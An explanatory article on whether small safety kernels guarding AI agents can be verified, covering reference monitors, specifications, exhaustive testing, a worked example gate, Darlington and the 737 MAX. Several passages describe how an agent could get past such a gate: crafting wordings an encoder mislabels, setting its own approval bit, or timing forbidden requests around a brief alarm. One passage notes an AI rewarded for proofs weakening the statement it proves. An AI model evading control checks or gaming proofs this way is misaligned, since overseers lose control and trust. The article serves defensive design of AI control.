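# Can a small safety kernel for AI control be verified as bug-free?

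## What a safety kernel is and what "bug-free" can mean

A safety kernel is a small, separate program that must approve every safety-relevant action of a larger system before the action takes effect. The larger system may be complicated, poorly understood or even hostile. It sends a request (open this valve, delete this file, pay this invoice) and the kernel permits or refuses it. The idea dates from 1972, in computer security. Engineers later applied it to physical hazards such as traffic signals, and people who worry about artificial intelligence are now interested in it. A kernel's small size is appealing because engineers may be able to test a very small program on every input it can receive, or to prove mathematically that it is correct. Nobody can do that for a mainstream operating system or a large AI model. Whether the resulting kernel is "bug-free" depends on which of several meanings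 of the term one uses.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of specialists that no available system could do this safely. The panel's main concern was a "malicious user," someone with a legitimate account who can write and run any program. Every known attempt by "tiger teams" to break into such systems had succeeded. The panel added that a failed attempt would have shown only that one team had found no flaw.

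The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a table, with users down the side and files and devices across the top. If the cell for a given user and file contains only "read", a request to write to the file fails. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that it always be invoked (a condition now known as complete mediation), and that it be small enough for one to be sure that its analysis and tests are complete. The second volume of the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* equates "small enough" with "capable of being proved to be correct".

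The panel used the Honeywell HIS 635 and its operating system, GCOS III, to show that these requirements were hard to meet. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system handled input and output on the user's behalf, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely, and it was not tamper-proof, since several break-ins had succeeded.

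Anderson used the term "security kernel" for the software that implements the reference monitor. He acknowledged that he was assuming the system identifies its users correctly, guards and locks protect the equipment, nobody interferes with the communication lines, and the hardware works.

### From secrets to hazards

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the same structure could guarantee properties other than security. He concluded that a kernel can rigorously rule out certain faults of commission, in which the system does something it should not do, as opposed to faults of omission, in which it fails to do something it should.

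The formal statement is short. Let op be the set of all operations, inside the kernel or outside it, and let op* be the set of all finite sequences of such operations. A kernel maintains a safety rule P if

∀α ∈ op*: P(α)

that is, if P holds after every possible sequence α. Nothing in the formula depends on who chooses the sequence, or why. A careless programmer and a saboteur can both produce only members of op*, so one proof covers them both.

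*A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) applies the idea to a realistic case. The source code of a traffic-light controller can exceed 10 megabytes, and the paper proposes placing a small kernel inside the controller. The kernel stores the colour of each light and when it last changed. In normal operation, at least one of any two conflicting directions must have a red light. A light must have been yellow for a set time before it turns red, and it can turn green only after all conflicting lights have been red for a clearance period. The rest of the controller can request any change, and the kernel blocks requests that would break these rules.

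Such a kernel cannot also make the traffic flow, because it can only refuse requests. If faulty software never requests a green light for the side road, the kernel has nothing to refuse, and the drivers there keep waiting even though every safety rule holds. Rushby argued that a kernel influences the software above it only through the facilities it does not provide. It can keep two programs apart or insist that steps happen in a certain order, but it cannot ensure that the programs perform those steps properly. The same limit follows from the formula. The set op* includes the empty sequence, in which nobody requests anything, and P must hold there too. A rule that requires the outside software to act is false of the empty sequence, so no kernel of this kind can maintain it.

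A designer can reduce this problem by giving the kernel an action of its own. Real traffic lights have a separate hardware device, the Malfunction Management Unit, which forces the signals into a flashing mode when it detects an unsafe condition. This works because flashing is a tolerable state for the lights to stay in. An aircraft in flight has no such state, and a kernel that refused every command to the control surfaces would make it crash. Even for traffic lights, Ammann counts an interruption of service as a safety concern.

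### Specification, test, proof and trusted base

A specification is a precise written statement of what the kernel must do. For the traffic light, one specification is "Of any two conflicting directions, at least one has a red light." If the program departs from the specification, it has an implementation bug. If the specification itself permits or requires something its authors did not want, it has a specification error.

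A test runs the program on a chosen case and compares the result with the specification. For example, a tester might set the northbound light to green, request green for the eastbound light as well, and expect the kernel to refuse. Strictly, a pass shows only that the program meets the specification in that case. Exhaustive testing covers every case by running every possible input in every possible state, where the state is whatever the kernel stores from earlier requests and uses in later decisions.

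A proof covers all the cases by argument. Suppose every light is red at the start, so the one-line rule holds. Suppose also that a red light can change only to green, and that the kernel allows this only after checking that all conflicting lights are red. Then if the rule holds before an operation, it also holds after it. By induction, it holds after any number of operations, which is what Rushby's formula requires. In a machine-checked proof, a small trusted program has checked each of these steps.

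The trusted base is everything that the guarantee depends on but nobody has proved correct. For the traffic light, it includes the clock, the wiring and usually the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions). If the clock runs at double speed, a yellow light meant to last four seconds lasts two, even though the proof is still valid.

### Three readings of "bug-free"

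Someone who calls a kernel bug-free may mean that the program meets its specification, that the specification matches what its writers intended, or that the installed system behaves safely. These are different claims, and any of them can be false of a traffic light system.

A program can fail to meet its specification even when the task looks trivial. Ammann cites an assessment of verification techniques that used a version of the traffic-light problem, in which most of the variants had latent safety-critical faults. A proof or a full test can rule out this kind of fault. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes a proof that the code of the seL4 operating-system kernel implements its specification, and calls this a very strong notion of freedom from implementation bugs, subject to stated assumptions.

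Software can meet its specification and still not do what people intended. The Malfunction Management Unit checks the delay between one direction's green and the next, and it accepts anything above 2.6 seconds. Suppose a traffic engineer decides that a junction needs six seconds, made up of four seconds of yellow and two with all the conflicting lights red. The unit would still accept a faulty controller that allows only five. The unit has no implementation bug, but its rule is loose because one figure has to serve every junction, so the engineer can't rely on it to enforce the six-second delay.

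No proof about the unit's program would reveal this. Heiser explains that people's expectations of a specification are informal, and a formal proof cannot compare a formal statement with an informal one. Developers can prove further properties of the specification, as seL4's developers did for confidentiality and integrity. Each such proof narrows the gap, but someone has to write down those properties too, and may get them wrong. Exhaustive testing has the same limit if the expected answers come from the specification, because a mistake in the specification will appear in both the program's answers and the expected ones.

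The installed system can misbehave even if the program and specification are both right. A short circuit can turn on two conflicting green lights while the controller issues a safe sequence of commands. The developers of seL4 acknowledge that their proof's predictions do not apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory. A proof's guarantee depends on assumptions about the physical world, which engineers have to support by other means, such as measurement and inspection.

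seL4's *What the Proof Implies* answers the question of whether the verified kernel has zero bugs with "Yes, of course, and no, of course not." Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* likewise rejects the step from "verified" to "0 bugs", because proofs have assumptions and a scope. The "yes" is fair if a bug is a departure from the specification, but it would be a serious overstatement if bugs include everything that might go wrong in a machine running seL4.

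### Undecidability and size

Two results in computer science may seem to make even the modest claim impossible. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s led to the result that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning every such property that some programs have and others lack.

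Given any program A, we can build a new program that runs A to its end and then performs a forbidden action. The new program is safe exactly when A never halts, so a perfect safety checker would also solve the halting problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) uses a construction of this kind in an impossibility theorem about gatekeeping AI agents. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a given alignment condition. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) does the same for general AI systems that face an unlimited range of inputs.

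These results are correct, but they rule out only a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. They do not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program, such as a safety kernel, is correct, especially if it was written with the proof in mind. Melo and colleagues themselves point out that one can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations.

The theorems also apply only to programs with unlimited memory. A deterministic program with finite memory has a finite number of configurations, N. If it runs for N steps without halting, it must have repeated a configuration and will loop forever, so running it for N steps shows whether it ever halts. Safety can be decided in a similar way, by visiting every state the program can reach and checking the rule in each one. Model checking automates this. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*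 also states that exact evaluation is possible for restricted systems with inputs of fixed length.

Finiteness alone does little to make a system verifiable, though. Every real computer is finite, including those that run the largest AI models. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, illustrated this in 1967 with a machine of a million two-state parts, which has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits.

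Small programs can run into the same problem. If Ammann's kernel controls a junction with eight directions, and each light has four settings (red, yellow, green or dark), the lights have 4^8 = 65,536 combinations. The kernel also stores one of three operating modes and one of two status values, for a total of 393,216 combinations, which a computer can check in moments. But the kernel must also record when each light last changed. If it stores each of those eight times as a 32-bit number, the total grows by a factor of 2^256, or roughly 10^77, and no computer will ever finish checking them all. The inductive proof about conflicting lights is no harder, because it doesn't require listing the times.

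### The attraction for AI

Wika and Knight, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, recommended the safety kernel because engineers can verify properties of a small kernel instead of a large body of application software. This argument is even more attractive when a learned model replaces the application software, because nobody knows how to fully specify a large model's good behaviour or prove that its billions of learned numbers satisfy such a specification. With a kernel in front of the model, developers don't have to do either. They also don't need to know what the model is trying to do or whether its training went well. The 1972 panel assumed that an enemy might have written the program the monitor controls, and Rushby's formula covers every request such a program could make. The forbidden action does not happen if the kernel is correct, its trusted base works as assumed, and the model has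 no other route to the outside world.

Ammann states that the safety rule for any kernel of Rushby's type may refer only to things the kernel controls. "No payment above $1,000 leaves this account without a second signature" can meet this condition if every payment passes through the kernel and the kernel can check the signatures. A kernel cannot enforce "The model never talks an employee into signing" because it does not control the employee's judgement, and a flawless proof of the payment rule would not make such persuasion less likely.

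## Writing the rule and limiting the inputs

Before anyone can test a safety kernel or prove it correct, its designers have to decide what information it receives and how it must respond in each situation. For example, a small gate might stand between an untrusted program, such as an AI agent, and a company's computer systems, and permit or refuse each action the program requests. A complete description of this gate fits on a page but is still easy to get wrong.

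### The example gate

For each request, the gate receives five pieces of information, or fields.

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Action class | 0 to 15, where 12 to 15 are irreversible actions | 4 |
| Resource tier | 0 to 3, where 3 is the most sensitive | 2 |
| Amount | 0 to 1,023 | 10 |
| Human approval | yes or no | 1 |
| Alarm | on or off | 1 |

The gate also stores a state, which is normal, restricted or halted. This takes two bits, which have four possible values, so one value is unused. A working gate never stores the unused value, but a memory fault could produce it, so the rule should specify what happens then.

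The gate permits a request exactly when all of these conditions hold:

- The state is normal or restricted.
- The alarm is off.
- If the action is irreversible or the resource is in tier 3, a human has approved the request.
- If the state is restricted, the amount is at most 100.

The gate then updates its state. It halts if there is an alarm or if its current state is halted or unused. An irreversible request without approval moves it from normal to restricted, where it stays unless an alarm halts it. No request can move the gate to a less restrictive state, so a person has to reset it from outside.

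Suppose an agent asks to archive a file (class 3, tier 1, amount 0) without approval. The gate permits this. The agent then asks to pay out 400 (class 12), again without approval. The gate refuses and becomes restricted. If the agent gets approval and repeats the request, the gate still refuses, because 400 is over the restricted limit. It would permit an approved payment of 90.

### Counting the cases

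The fields take up 18 bits and the state takes two, so the gate can face 2^20 = 1,048,576 different cases.

The permitted cases can be counted by first ignoring the amount. Action class and tier combine in 16 × 4 = 64 ways. All 64 are acceptable with approval, but without it only the 12 reversible classes in the three lower tiers are, which adds 12 × 3 = 36 and makes 100 acceptable combinations. In the normal state, each combination is permitted with any of the 1,024 amounts, which gives 102,400 cases. In the restricted state, each is permitted only with the 101 amounts from 0 to 100, which gives 10,100. The total is 112,500, or about 11% of all cases. A programmer who forgets that zero is an amount will get 112,300, so this count can expose a misreading of the rule.

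The restricted limit applies to each request separately, so a program can move 1,000 by sending ten requests for 100. To prevent this, the gate would have to keep a running total. If it stores the total as a 32-bit number, each original case becomes about 4.3 billion cases, and the gate has 2^52 in all, or roughly 4.5 quadrillion. A laptop can run through the original million in moments, but checking this many is a serious computation.

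A designer can cut the number of cases to 2^28, about 268 million, by rounding every amount up to the next hundred and counting hundreds in an 8-bit field. But ten requests for 1 each would then count as 1,000 instead of 10, so the gate would refuse some harmless requests.

Free text has too many possible values to check one by one. A 100-character message written with the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard can take about 10^198 forms. A proof can still cover all of them if the rule ignores the text or uses it in some simple way, such as limiting its length. But nobody can prove that a kernel correctly enforces a rule like "refuse threatening messages", because nobody has a precise definition of a threatening message.

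### Checking the rule before the program

The English description of the gate above contains two mistakes. First, it doesn't say what happens to the state when a normal gate receives an ordinary request. A human reader will assume that the state stays normal, but the description leaves it undefined in 114,688 cases. Second, when the gate is normal, the alarm is on, and an irreversible request arrives without approval, one sentence sends the gate to halted and another sends it to restricted. This conflict affects 16,384 cases. If the programmer chooses "restricted" and the alarm sounds only briefly, an agent could avoid a halt by sending a forbidden request at the right moment, and then carry on with small actions.

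A table makes such mistakes easier to see. In the one below, the alarm takes priority, and the state stays normal after ordinary requests. "Cleared" means the request has approval or doesn't need it.

| State | Alarm | Request | Answer | Next state | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halted or unused | on or off | any | refuse | halted | 524,288 |
| Normal or restricted | on | any | refuse | halted | 262,144 |
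| Normal | off | irreversible, no approval | refuse | restricted | 16,384 |
| Normal | off | reversible, tier 3, no approval | refuse | normal | 12,288 |
| Normal | off | cleared | permit | normal | 102,400 |
| Restricted | off | not cleared | refuse | restricted | 28,672 |
| Restricted | off | cleared, amount over 100 | refuse | restricted | 92,300 |
| Restricted | off | cleared, amount at most 100 | permit | restricted | 10,100 |

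Exactly one row should match each case. If no row matches, the specification has a gap. If two rows match and give different results, they conflict. The last column adds up to 1,048,576, which suggests that the rows cover each case once but doesn't prove it, since a gap and an overlap of the same size would cancel out. A short program can check this by counting the matching rows for every case. If the table has too many cases to list, a theorem prover can show that every case matches at least one row and that no case matches two.

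A complete and consistent specification can still be vacuous, meaning that useless or wrong programs also satisfy it. For example, a gate that refuses every request satisfies the rule "The gate never permits an irreversible request without approval", and so does a gate that ignores the alarm. The words "exactly when" in the example gate's rule prevent this, because they require the gate to permit the request in 112,500 cases. If the rule said "only when" instead, the gate could permit or refuse the request in each of those cases, so 2^112,500 different patterns of answers would meet the specification, including the one with no permissions.

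Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, list other ways a theorem can be true but useless. They also warn that an AI system rewarded for completing proofs may weaken the statement it has to prove. One of their examples is a theorem whose conditions nothing satisfies. For the gate, this could be "The gate refuses every amount above 5,000." The amount field stops at 1,023, so the statement is true of every gate, even one that permits everything. The remedy is to count the cases to which a statement applies, because a proof that covers no cases is worthless.

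Engineers can also find gaps in the specification by breaking the gate on purpose. Suppose the specification consists of three statements: the gate permits nothing while the alarm is on, it permits no irreversible action without approval, and it never leaves the halted state by itself. If an engineer deletes the check on tier 3, the broken gate still satisfies all three statements, so the specification lacks one about tier 3. Checking the gate against the full table reveals any change to an answer or a next state. For example, replacing "at most 100" with "below 100" produces wrong answers in exactly 100 cases.

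None of these checks can show whether 100 is a sensible limit, or whether the company wanted a limit on single requests. People who know the business have to read the rule and judge it.

### Tables for a nuclear reactor

Tables of this kind were used at Darlington, a nuclear plant with four reactors east of Toronto. Each reactor has two independent shutdown systems, described in *Case study* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1994). One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects liquid poison into the moderator, the substance that slows the neutrons down. In 1982 the plant's operator, Ontario Hydro, decided to let computers make all the decisions in both systems, which no Canadian plant had done before.

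By the late 1980s the software existed and had been rigorously tested, but the requirements documents lacked detail and the regulator had no experience in judging such software. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes how engineers, on the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, then described each shutdown system in mathematically precise tables. A team of analysts worked backwards from the code, writing a table for each subprogram that gave its outputs directly in terms of its inputs, without the intermediate variables that make code hard to follow. A team independent of these analysts compared the two sets of tables. Where they differed, analysts had to work out whether the difference changed the software's behaviour, since two formulas can look different and still always give the same result.

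The regulator was satisfied that the systems would work safely and granted a provisional licence in 1990. But the licence allowed no changes to the shutdown software, and Ontario Hydro had to redesign it. The regulator feared that after even a modest change, nobody could judge the software's safety without repeating the whole exercise, which had already delayed the plant at great cost.

For the redesign, the engineers wrote tables for both the requirements and the software design from the start. They could then compare the design with the requirements and the code with the design, and each comparison was much smaller than the original one. Lawford and Wassyng (2012) review the design comparison in detail in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*. The engineers also wrote constants as ranges and verified the software for the whole range, so a later change within the range needed no new verification.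 The company could do the same with the example gate's limit of 100. If it might someday want any limit from 0 to 500, it can test all 501 versions, which takes about 525 million cases, and then change the limit within that range without retesting.

Nuclear engineers who could not have written the tables could still read them and judge whether the specified behaviour was right. This is probably the best argument for tables, because comparing code with its specification cannot reveal a mistake in the specification. Pilots who reviewed an early specification of this kind, for the flight software of the US Navy's A-7E aircraft, found hundreds of errors of detail. Wassyng and Lawford judge the Darlington method favourably, but they have a stake in it because they used it on these projects themselves. The regulator's demand for a redesign is more neutral evidence, and it shows that writing tables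 after the code is an expensive way to find out what the code does.

### How specifications go wrong

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She examined those with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each one, she traced the fault in the program to a human mistake, and the mistake to a weakness in how the teams worked.

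The largest category was behavioural faults, in which a function existed but did the wrong thing. These made up 52% of the Voyager errors and 47% of the Galileo errors. In other cases, the software left out a necessary operation, often a check that the incoming data were reasonable. Other faults were wrong values in a condition or limit, like writing 1,000 instead of 100 in the example gate. These wrong values were especially dangerous, and 73% of them were safety-related. The remaining faults were in the interfaces between the software and other components, and they came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams.

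Apart from the interface faults, the main cause was that people had failed to recognise or understand the requirements. This category can include implementation bugs as well as specification errors. If a programmer misunderstands a correct written requirement, a proof against the specification would catch the resulting bug. A better measure of specification errors is how often a requirement was missing, which was the case in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. A proof would have caught none of those, unless writing a precise specification had prompted someone to notice the gap. Lutz recommended formal specification partly for this reason. Her sample comes from two spacecraft of an earlier era and contains only errors that had survived until late testing, so the percentages may not apply to a small gate.

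Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* supports the same conclusion with a newer and broader sample of 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most involving spacecraft, launch vehicles or aircraft. In 40% of the incidents, additional code could have prevented the problem, which usually means that nobody had anticipated the situation. None came from a compiler, programming language or operating system. These judgements were made in hindsight, and Prokop doubts that a realistic requirements document would have covered many of the missing cases. She mentions the F-22 fighter, whose software had trouble in 2007 when the aircraft crossed the international date line. A specification with no field for the date line can pass every completeness check in the previous section.

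The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this happens in a small safety function. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two aircraft crashed after MCAS acted on false readings, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reconstructs the decisions behind the system.

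The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In the original design, it could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the system act at lower speeds. It could also act repeatedly, and did so more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the Indonesian flight.

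Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board later concluded that Boeing had not evaluated all the alerts that could accompany such a failure. A joint review by several countries' aviation authorities found no studies to support the official guidance on pilots' reaction times.

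Whether MCAS had a specification error depends on which document counts as the specification. Boeing's written requirements said that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive and must not have any "objectionable interaction" with the piloting of the aircraft. The House Committee found that MCAS broke both requirements in both accidents, so by that standard the design was wrong. But the use of one sensor, the 2.5 degrees and the repeated activation were all part of the detailed design, so a proof that the code carried out that design would not have prevented the accidents. Boeing lacked a convincing argument that the detailed design satisfied the broader requirements, and "objectionable interaction" is too vague for that argument to be a proof.

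The investigators also found that Boeing engineers had raised the problem. In December 2015 one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another asked what would happen with faulty readings, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Writing a table might have forced Boeing to settle the question, but only if the table had included both sensors. A table for software that receives one reading can have a row for every possible value and still have no row for "the sensors disagree". Limiting the inputs makes a specification easier to complete, but the specification then can't cover anything that only the missing inputs would reveal.

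Boeing's version of MCAS for another aircraft, the KC-46 Air Force tanker, took in more sensor data and had less control over the aircraft. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let the pilots switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

### Turning a request into fields

The example gate is small partly because another component, the encoder, does the hard work of interpreting requests. An AI agent produces a command, a piece of code or a sentence such as "Move the old invoices to the archive and clear the folder." The encoder has to turn this into an action class, a resource tier and an amount. The approval and the alarm must come from sources the agent can't control, since an agent that could set its own approval bit could use that alone to get past the gate.

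Let r be a request and let e(r) be the fields that the encoder produces from it. A correct gate guarantees that if e(r) has class 12 or above and nobody has approved it, the gate refuses. The company wants something else, namely that if carrying out r would be irreversible and nobody has approved it, the gate refuses. To get from one to the other, we need a further statement:

whenever r is irreversible, the class in e(r) is at least 12.

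No test or proof of the gate supports this statement. All 1,048,576 cases begin with the fields already filled in.

Suppose the encoder is a learned model that correctly labels 999 out of every 1,000 irreversible requests. If an agent makes 10,000 such requests without approval, a bug-free gate will permit about ten of them, provided the alarm is off and the wrong labels don't call for approval on other grounds. The number is likely to be higher if the agent is trying to get through, because it can look for wordings that the encoder mislabels, and the average error rate on ordinary requests doesn't measure how often that would succeed. Every guarantee about irreversible actions now depends on the learned model, so the model has become part of the trusted base, which the kernel was meant to keep free of such models.

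The simplest remedy is to compute the fields with ordinary code. The agent may call only operations from a fixed list, and a lookup table assigns each one a class, such as class 3 for "archive file" and class 12 for "send payment". If there are 200 operations, a person can review all 200 rows. But some operations don't have one natural class. For example, overwriting a file is reversible only if a backup exists. The code can check for a backup, which adds the backup system to the trusted base, or it can treat every overwrite as irreversible, which leads to many more requests for human approval.

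The encoder must also read each request the same way as the system that carries it out. A payment request might contain two amounts, 50 and 5,000. If the encoder uses the first and the payment service uses the last, the gate approves 50 and the company pays 5,000. Strict parsing prevents this by accepting only requests that follow an exact format, with every field present once and nothing left over. It is even safer to discard the original request after parsing and build a new one from the parsed fields, so that the gate's decision and the payment use the same amount.

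Numbers can still be wrong in a strict format. The amount field has ten bits. If the code keeps only the last ten bits of a larger number, a payment of 1,124 becomes 100, and a restricted gate will permit it with approval. The encoder should refuse any amount above 1,023 before it fills in the field. A similar mistake destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when a conversion from one number format to another overflowed. The encoder and the gate must also use the same units. Prokop lists the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, which resulted from confusing metric and imperial units.

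The kernel should refuse anything that the encoder does not recognise. An unfamiliar operation may be harmless, but nobody has checked it. This policy makes the lookup table safe even when it is incomplete, but the agent can't use a new tool until someone adds a row for it. The table will also keep growing. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that engineers of complicated critical systems still discover requirements after deployment.

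These remedies leave some room for a learned model. Simple code can set a minimum class and tier, which the model may raise but never lower. In the example gate, raising either value never turns a refusal into a permission, and it can change the state only by making it stricter. So a mistaken or manipulated model can cause unnecessary refusals, but it can't weaken what the simple code guarantees. The model also adds some protection in cases that the code can't recognise, but that extra protection isn't verified.

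The aerospace record gives some idea of how much this step matters. In Prokop's sample, 15% of the incidents began with unexpected sensor input and another 11% with a wrong command. One was the loss of the Soviet probe Phobos 1 in 1988, after controllers sent an erroneous command that nothing had checked. A proof of the decision logic would not have covered the inputs that started these incidents, which make up about a quarter of the sample. These systems did not have learned encoders, so the figures cannot show how often such an encoder would fail.

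The checklist by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues in *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* covers whether the specification handles out-of-range values for every input, and what the software does if an expected input never arrives. In the example gate, if "alarm on" is a 1 and someone cuts the alarm wire, the gate may read a 0 for ever and carry on as normal. It is better to require a continuous "all clear" signal and treat its absence as an alarm.

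### When refusal is dangerous

All of these remedies refuse the action when there is doubt. That works for payments, where the usual harm is a delay, and for a reactor shutdown system, where the designers can choose shutdown as the response to doubt. It fails when the larger system needs correct actions continuously, as the aircraft in flight mentioned earlier does.

Ariane 5 had this problem. The overflow occurred in the units that measured the rocket's motion. Engineers had written their software for Ariane 4, on which the overflow had seemed physically impossible. According to Easterbrook (2005), the designers had assumed that any such error would come from a random hardware fault, so a unit that detected one shut itself down and left the work to a backup. That is reasonable when a component breaks, but the backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way. The main computer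 then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket began to break up 33 seconds after launch.

The safe response to a suspicious reading would have been for MCAS to do nothing, because the pilots could fly the aircraft without it. Two safety-related functions can therefore need opposite defaults, and designers have to choose each default by working out how the larger system will respond to it.

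The example gate has a milder form of this problem. In the halted state it refuses everything, including a request to cancel a mistaken payment or restart a cooling pump. A single false alarm can halt the gate, and an agent can put it into the restricted state at any time by sending one forbidden request. The designers could reserve class 0 for actions that make the situation safer, and permit it in every state. That would add 57,661 permitted cases. Somebody would also have to make sure that every operation in class 0 is harmless at any time and in any order, and even cancelling a payment is harmful if it was for the electricity that runs the pump.

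The gate can also refuse and call a human. Its designers must then assume how quickly that person will understand the problem and act, as Boeing did when it assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. They should measure this time under realistic conditions.

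## Testing every possible case

A test program can check the example gate on all 1,048,576 possible cases, one for each combination of state and request fields. It needs a reference, which is a second version of the rule that someone writes from the eight-row table without seeing the gate's code. For each case, the program puts the gate into the given state, submits the request, and compares the gate's answer and next state with those of the reference. If they differ, at least one of the two versions is wrong, and a person checks the table to find out which. If they agree in every case and the reference is right, the gate has no implementation bugs.

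The test program can contain mistakes too. For instance, if its loop stops one short, it never tries the amount 1,023. The totals worked out earlier help catch such mistakes, because a complete run must count 1,048,576 cases and 112,500 permissions.

Most software gets only a sample of tests. Suppose the gate has a single faulty case: in the normal state with the alarm off, it permits an unapproved class 15 action in tier 2 with the amount 777. If a tester picks 10,000 cases at random, the chance of hitting the faulty one is

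1 − (1 − 1/2^20)^10,000 ≈ 0.0095,

or about 1%. To reach 99%, the tester would need about 4.8 million random tests, because random choices repeat some cases and miss others. The full run needs less than a quarter of that number and always finds the fault.

Random testing is better at catching ordinary mistakes. If the programmer writes "below 100" instead of "at most 100", 10,000 random tests have a 61% chance of hitting at least one of the 100 faulty cases. But a single faulty case can be enough for an agent looking for a way past the kernel, or for a programmer who put it there on purpose.

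### How far brute force goes

With well-tuned code, one processor core might check a billion simple cases a second. The table shows how long a full test would take at that rate.

| Bits | Example | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | the example gate | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond |
| 32 | one 32-bit number | 4 seconds | 4 milliseconds |
| 52 | the gate with a 32-bit running total | 52 days | 75 minutes |
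| 64 | two 32-bit numbers | 585 years | 7 months |
| 128 | four 32-bit numbers | 10^22 years | 10^19 years |

Each extra bit doubles the testing time, so a thousand times as much computing power is enough for only ten more bits. A designer can often remove ten bits, with no drawback, by giving the kernel a smaller field.

A billion tests a second is also optimistic for anything complicated. A developer reports in a comment in Oil Shell's *float test.cc* that testing every 32-bit floating-point number took 12 minutes without parallel processing, or about six million tests a second. At that speed, testing the example gate would still take less than a fifth of a second, but testing the version with a running total would take 24 years.

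### Full tests of 32-bit functions

Programmers have tested real software on every possible input, notably mathematical functions such as the sine and the logarithm. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits, so a computer can rarely store a sine exactly and has to round it. A function is correctly rounded if it always returns the exact value, rounded once to fit the format. Programmers measure errors in units in the last place, where one unit is the gap between neighbouring numbers the format can hold.

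Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, compared 13 libraries of such functions. For 32-bit functions with one input, they tried all 4,278,190,080 finite numbers and compared the results with more precise calculations by another library, GNU MPFR. The square root was correctly rounded for every input in every library. So were all the one-input functions in the LLVM library and 30 of those in the GNU C library. In several other libraries, the error in the logarithm of the gamma function reached millions of units in the last place. (The unit is tiny when the true value is near zero, so a large count there can still be a small error in absolute terms.)

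Sampling can easily miss such errors, as an earlier set of full tests shows. *RLIBM-32* (2021) reports that several functions in the GNU library gave wrong results for several million of the 4.3 billion possible inputs, while functions in Intel's library did so for several thousand. Intel's error rate is about one in a million, as rare as the single faulty case in the example gate, so 10,000 random tests would probably find none of the errors.

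Whether these wrong results are bugs depends on the specification. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires correct rounding for the square root but only recommends it for functions like the sine, so a library that gets the last digit of a sine wrong still meets the standard. The GNU library's manual lists the largest known errors of its functions, but Gladman and colleagues point out that some of the true errors are larger. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*, Zimmermann (August 2026) announced a new edition of the comparison, in which the GNU and LLVM libraries have more correctly rounded functions than before.

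Functions with two inputs have too many possible cases to test them all. The power function x^y has about 2^61 pairs of positive 32-bit inputs whose results are neither too large nor too small for the format. Gladman and colleagues therefore used a search program that splits the range of inputs in half, tries about a million random values in each half, and continues in the half where it found the larger error. Because this search can miss the worst case, their table gives only the largest known error for two-input functions, whereas its figures for one-input functions are true maximums.

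Testing every case in part of a range can sometimes be enough to cover the whole range. *Inexactness and Correction of Floating-Point Reciprocal, Division and Square Root* (2024) presents code that corrects small errors in approximate results, and reports testing it on every 32-bit number between 1 and 2, combined with errors of zero to seven units. Numbers outside that range have the same digits as numbers inside it and differ only in scale, so the result also applies to them, provided the argument about scaling is correct.

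### What the program remembers

Testing every input can miss errors if the results also depend on the processor's state. Part of that state is the rounding mode, which is set by earlier instructions and determines whether later results are rounded to the nearest available number, towards zero, up or down. AMD's 32-bit hyperbolic tangent function is correct for every input when the processor rounds to the nearest number, but when it rounds towards zero, the function returns exactly 1 for an input of about 9.01 instead of the next available number below 1.

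The remedy is to repeat the test in each rounding mode. *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025) tested all 4 billion inputs in each of four rounding modes. *RLIBM-ALL* (2021) tested every input in 161 number formats under five modes.

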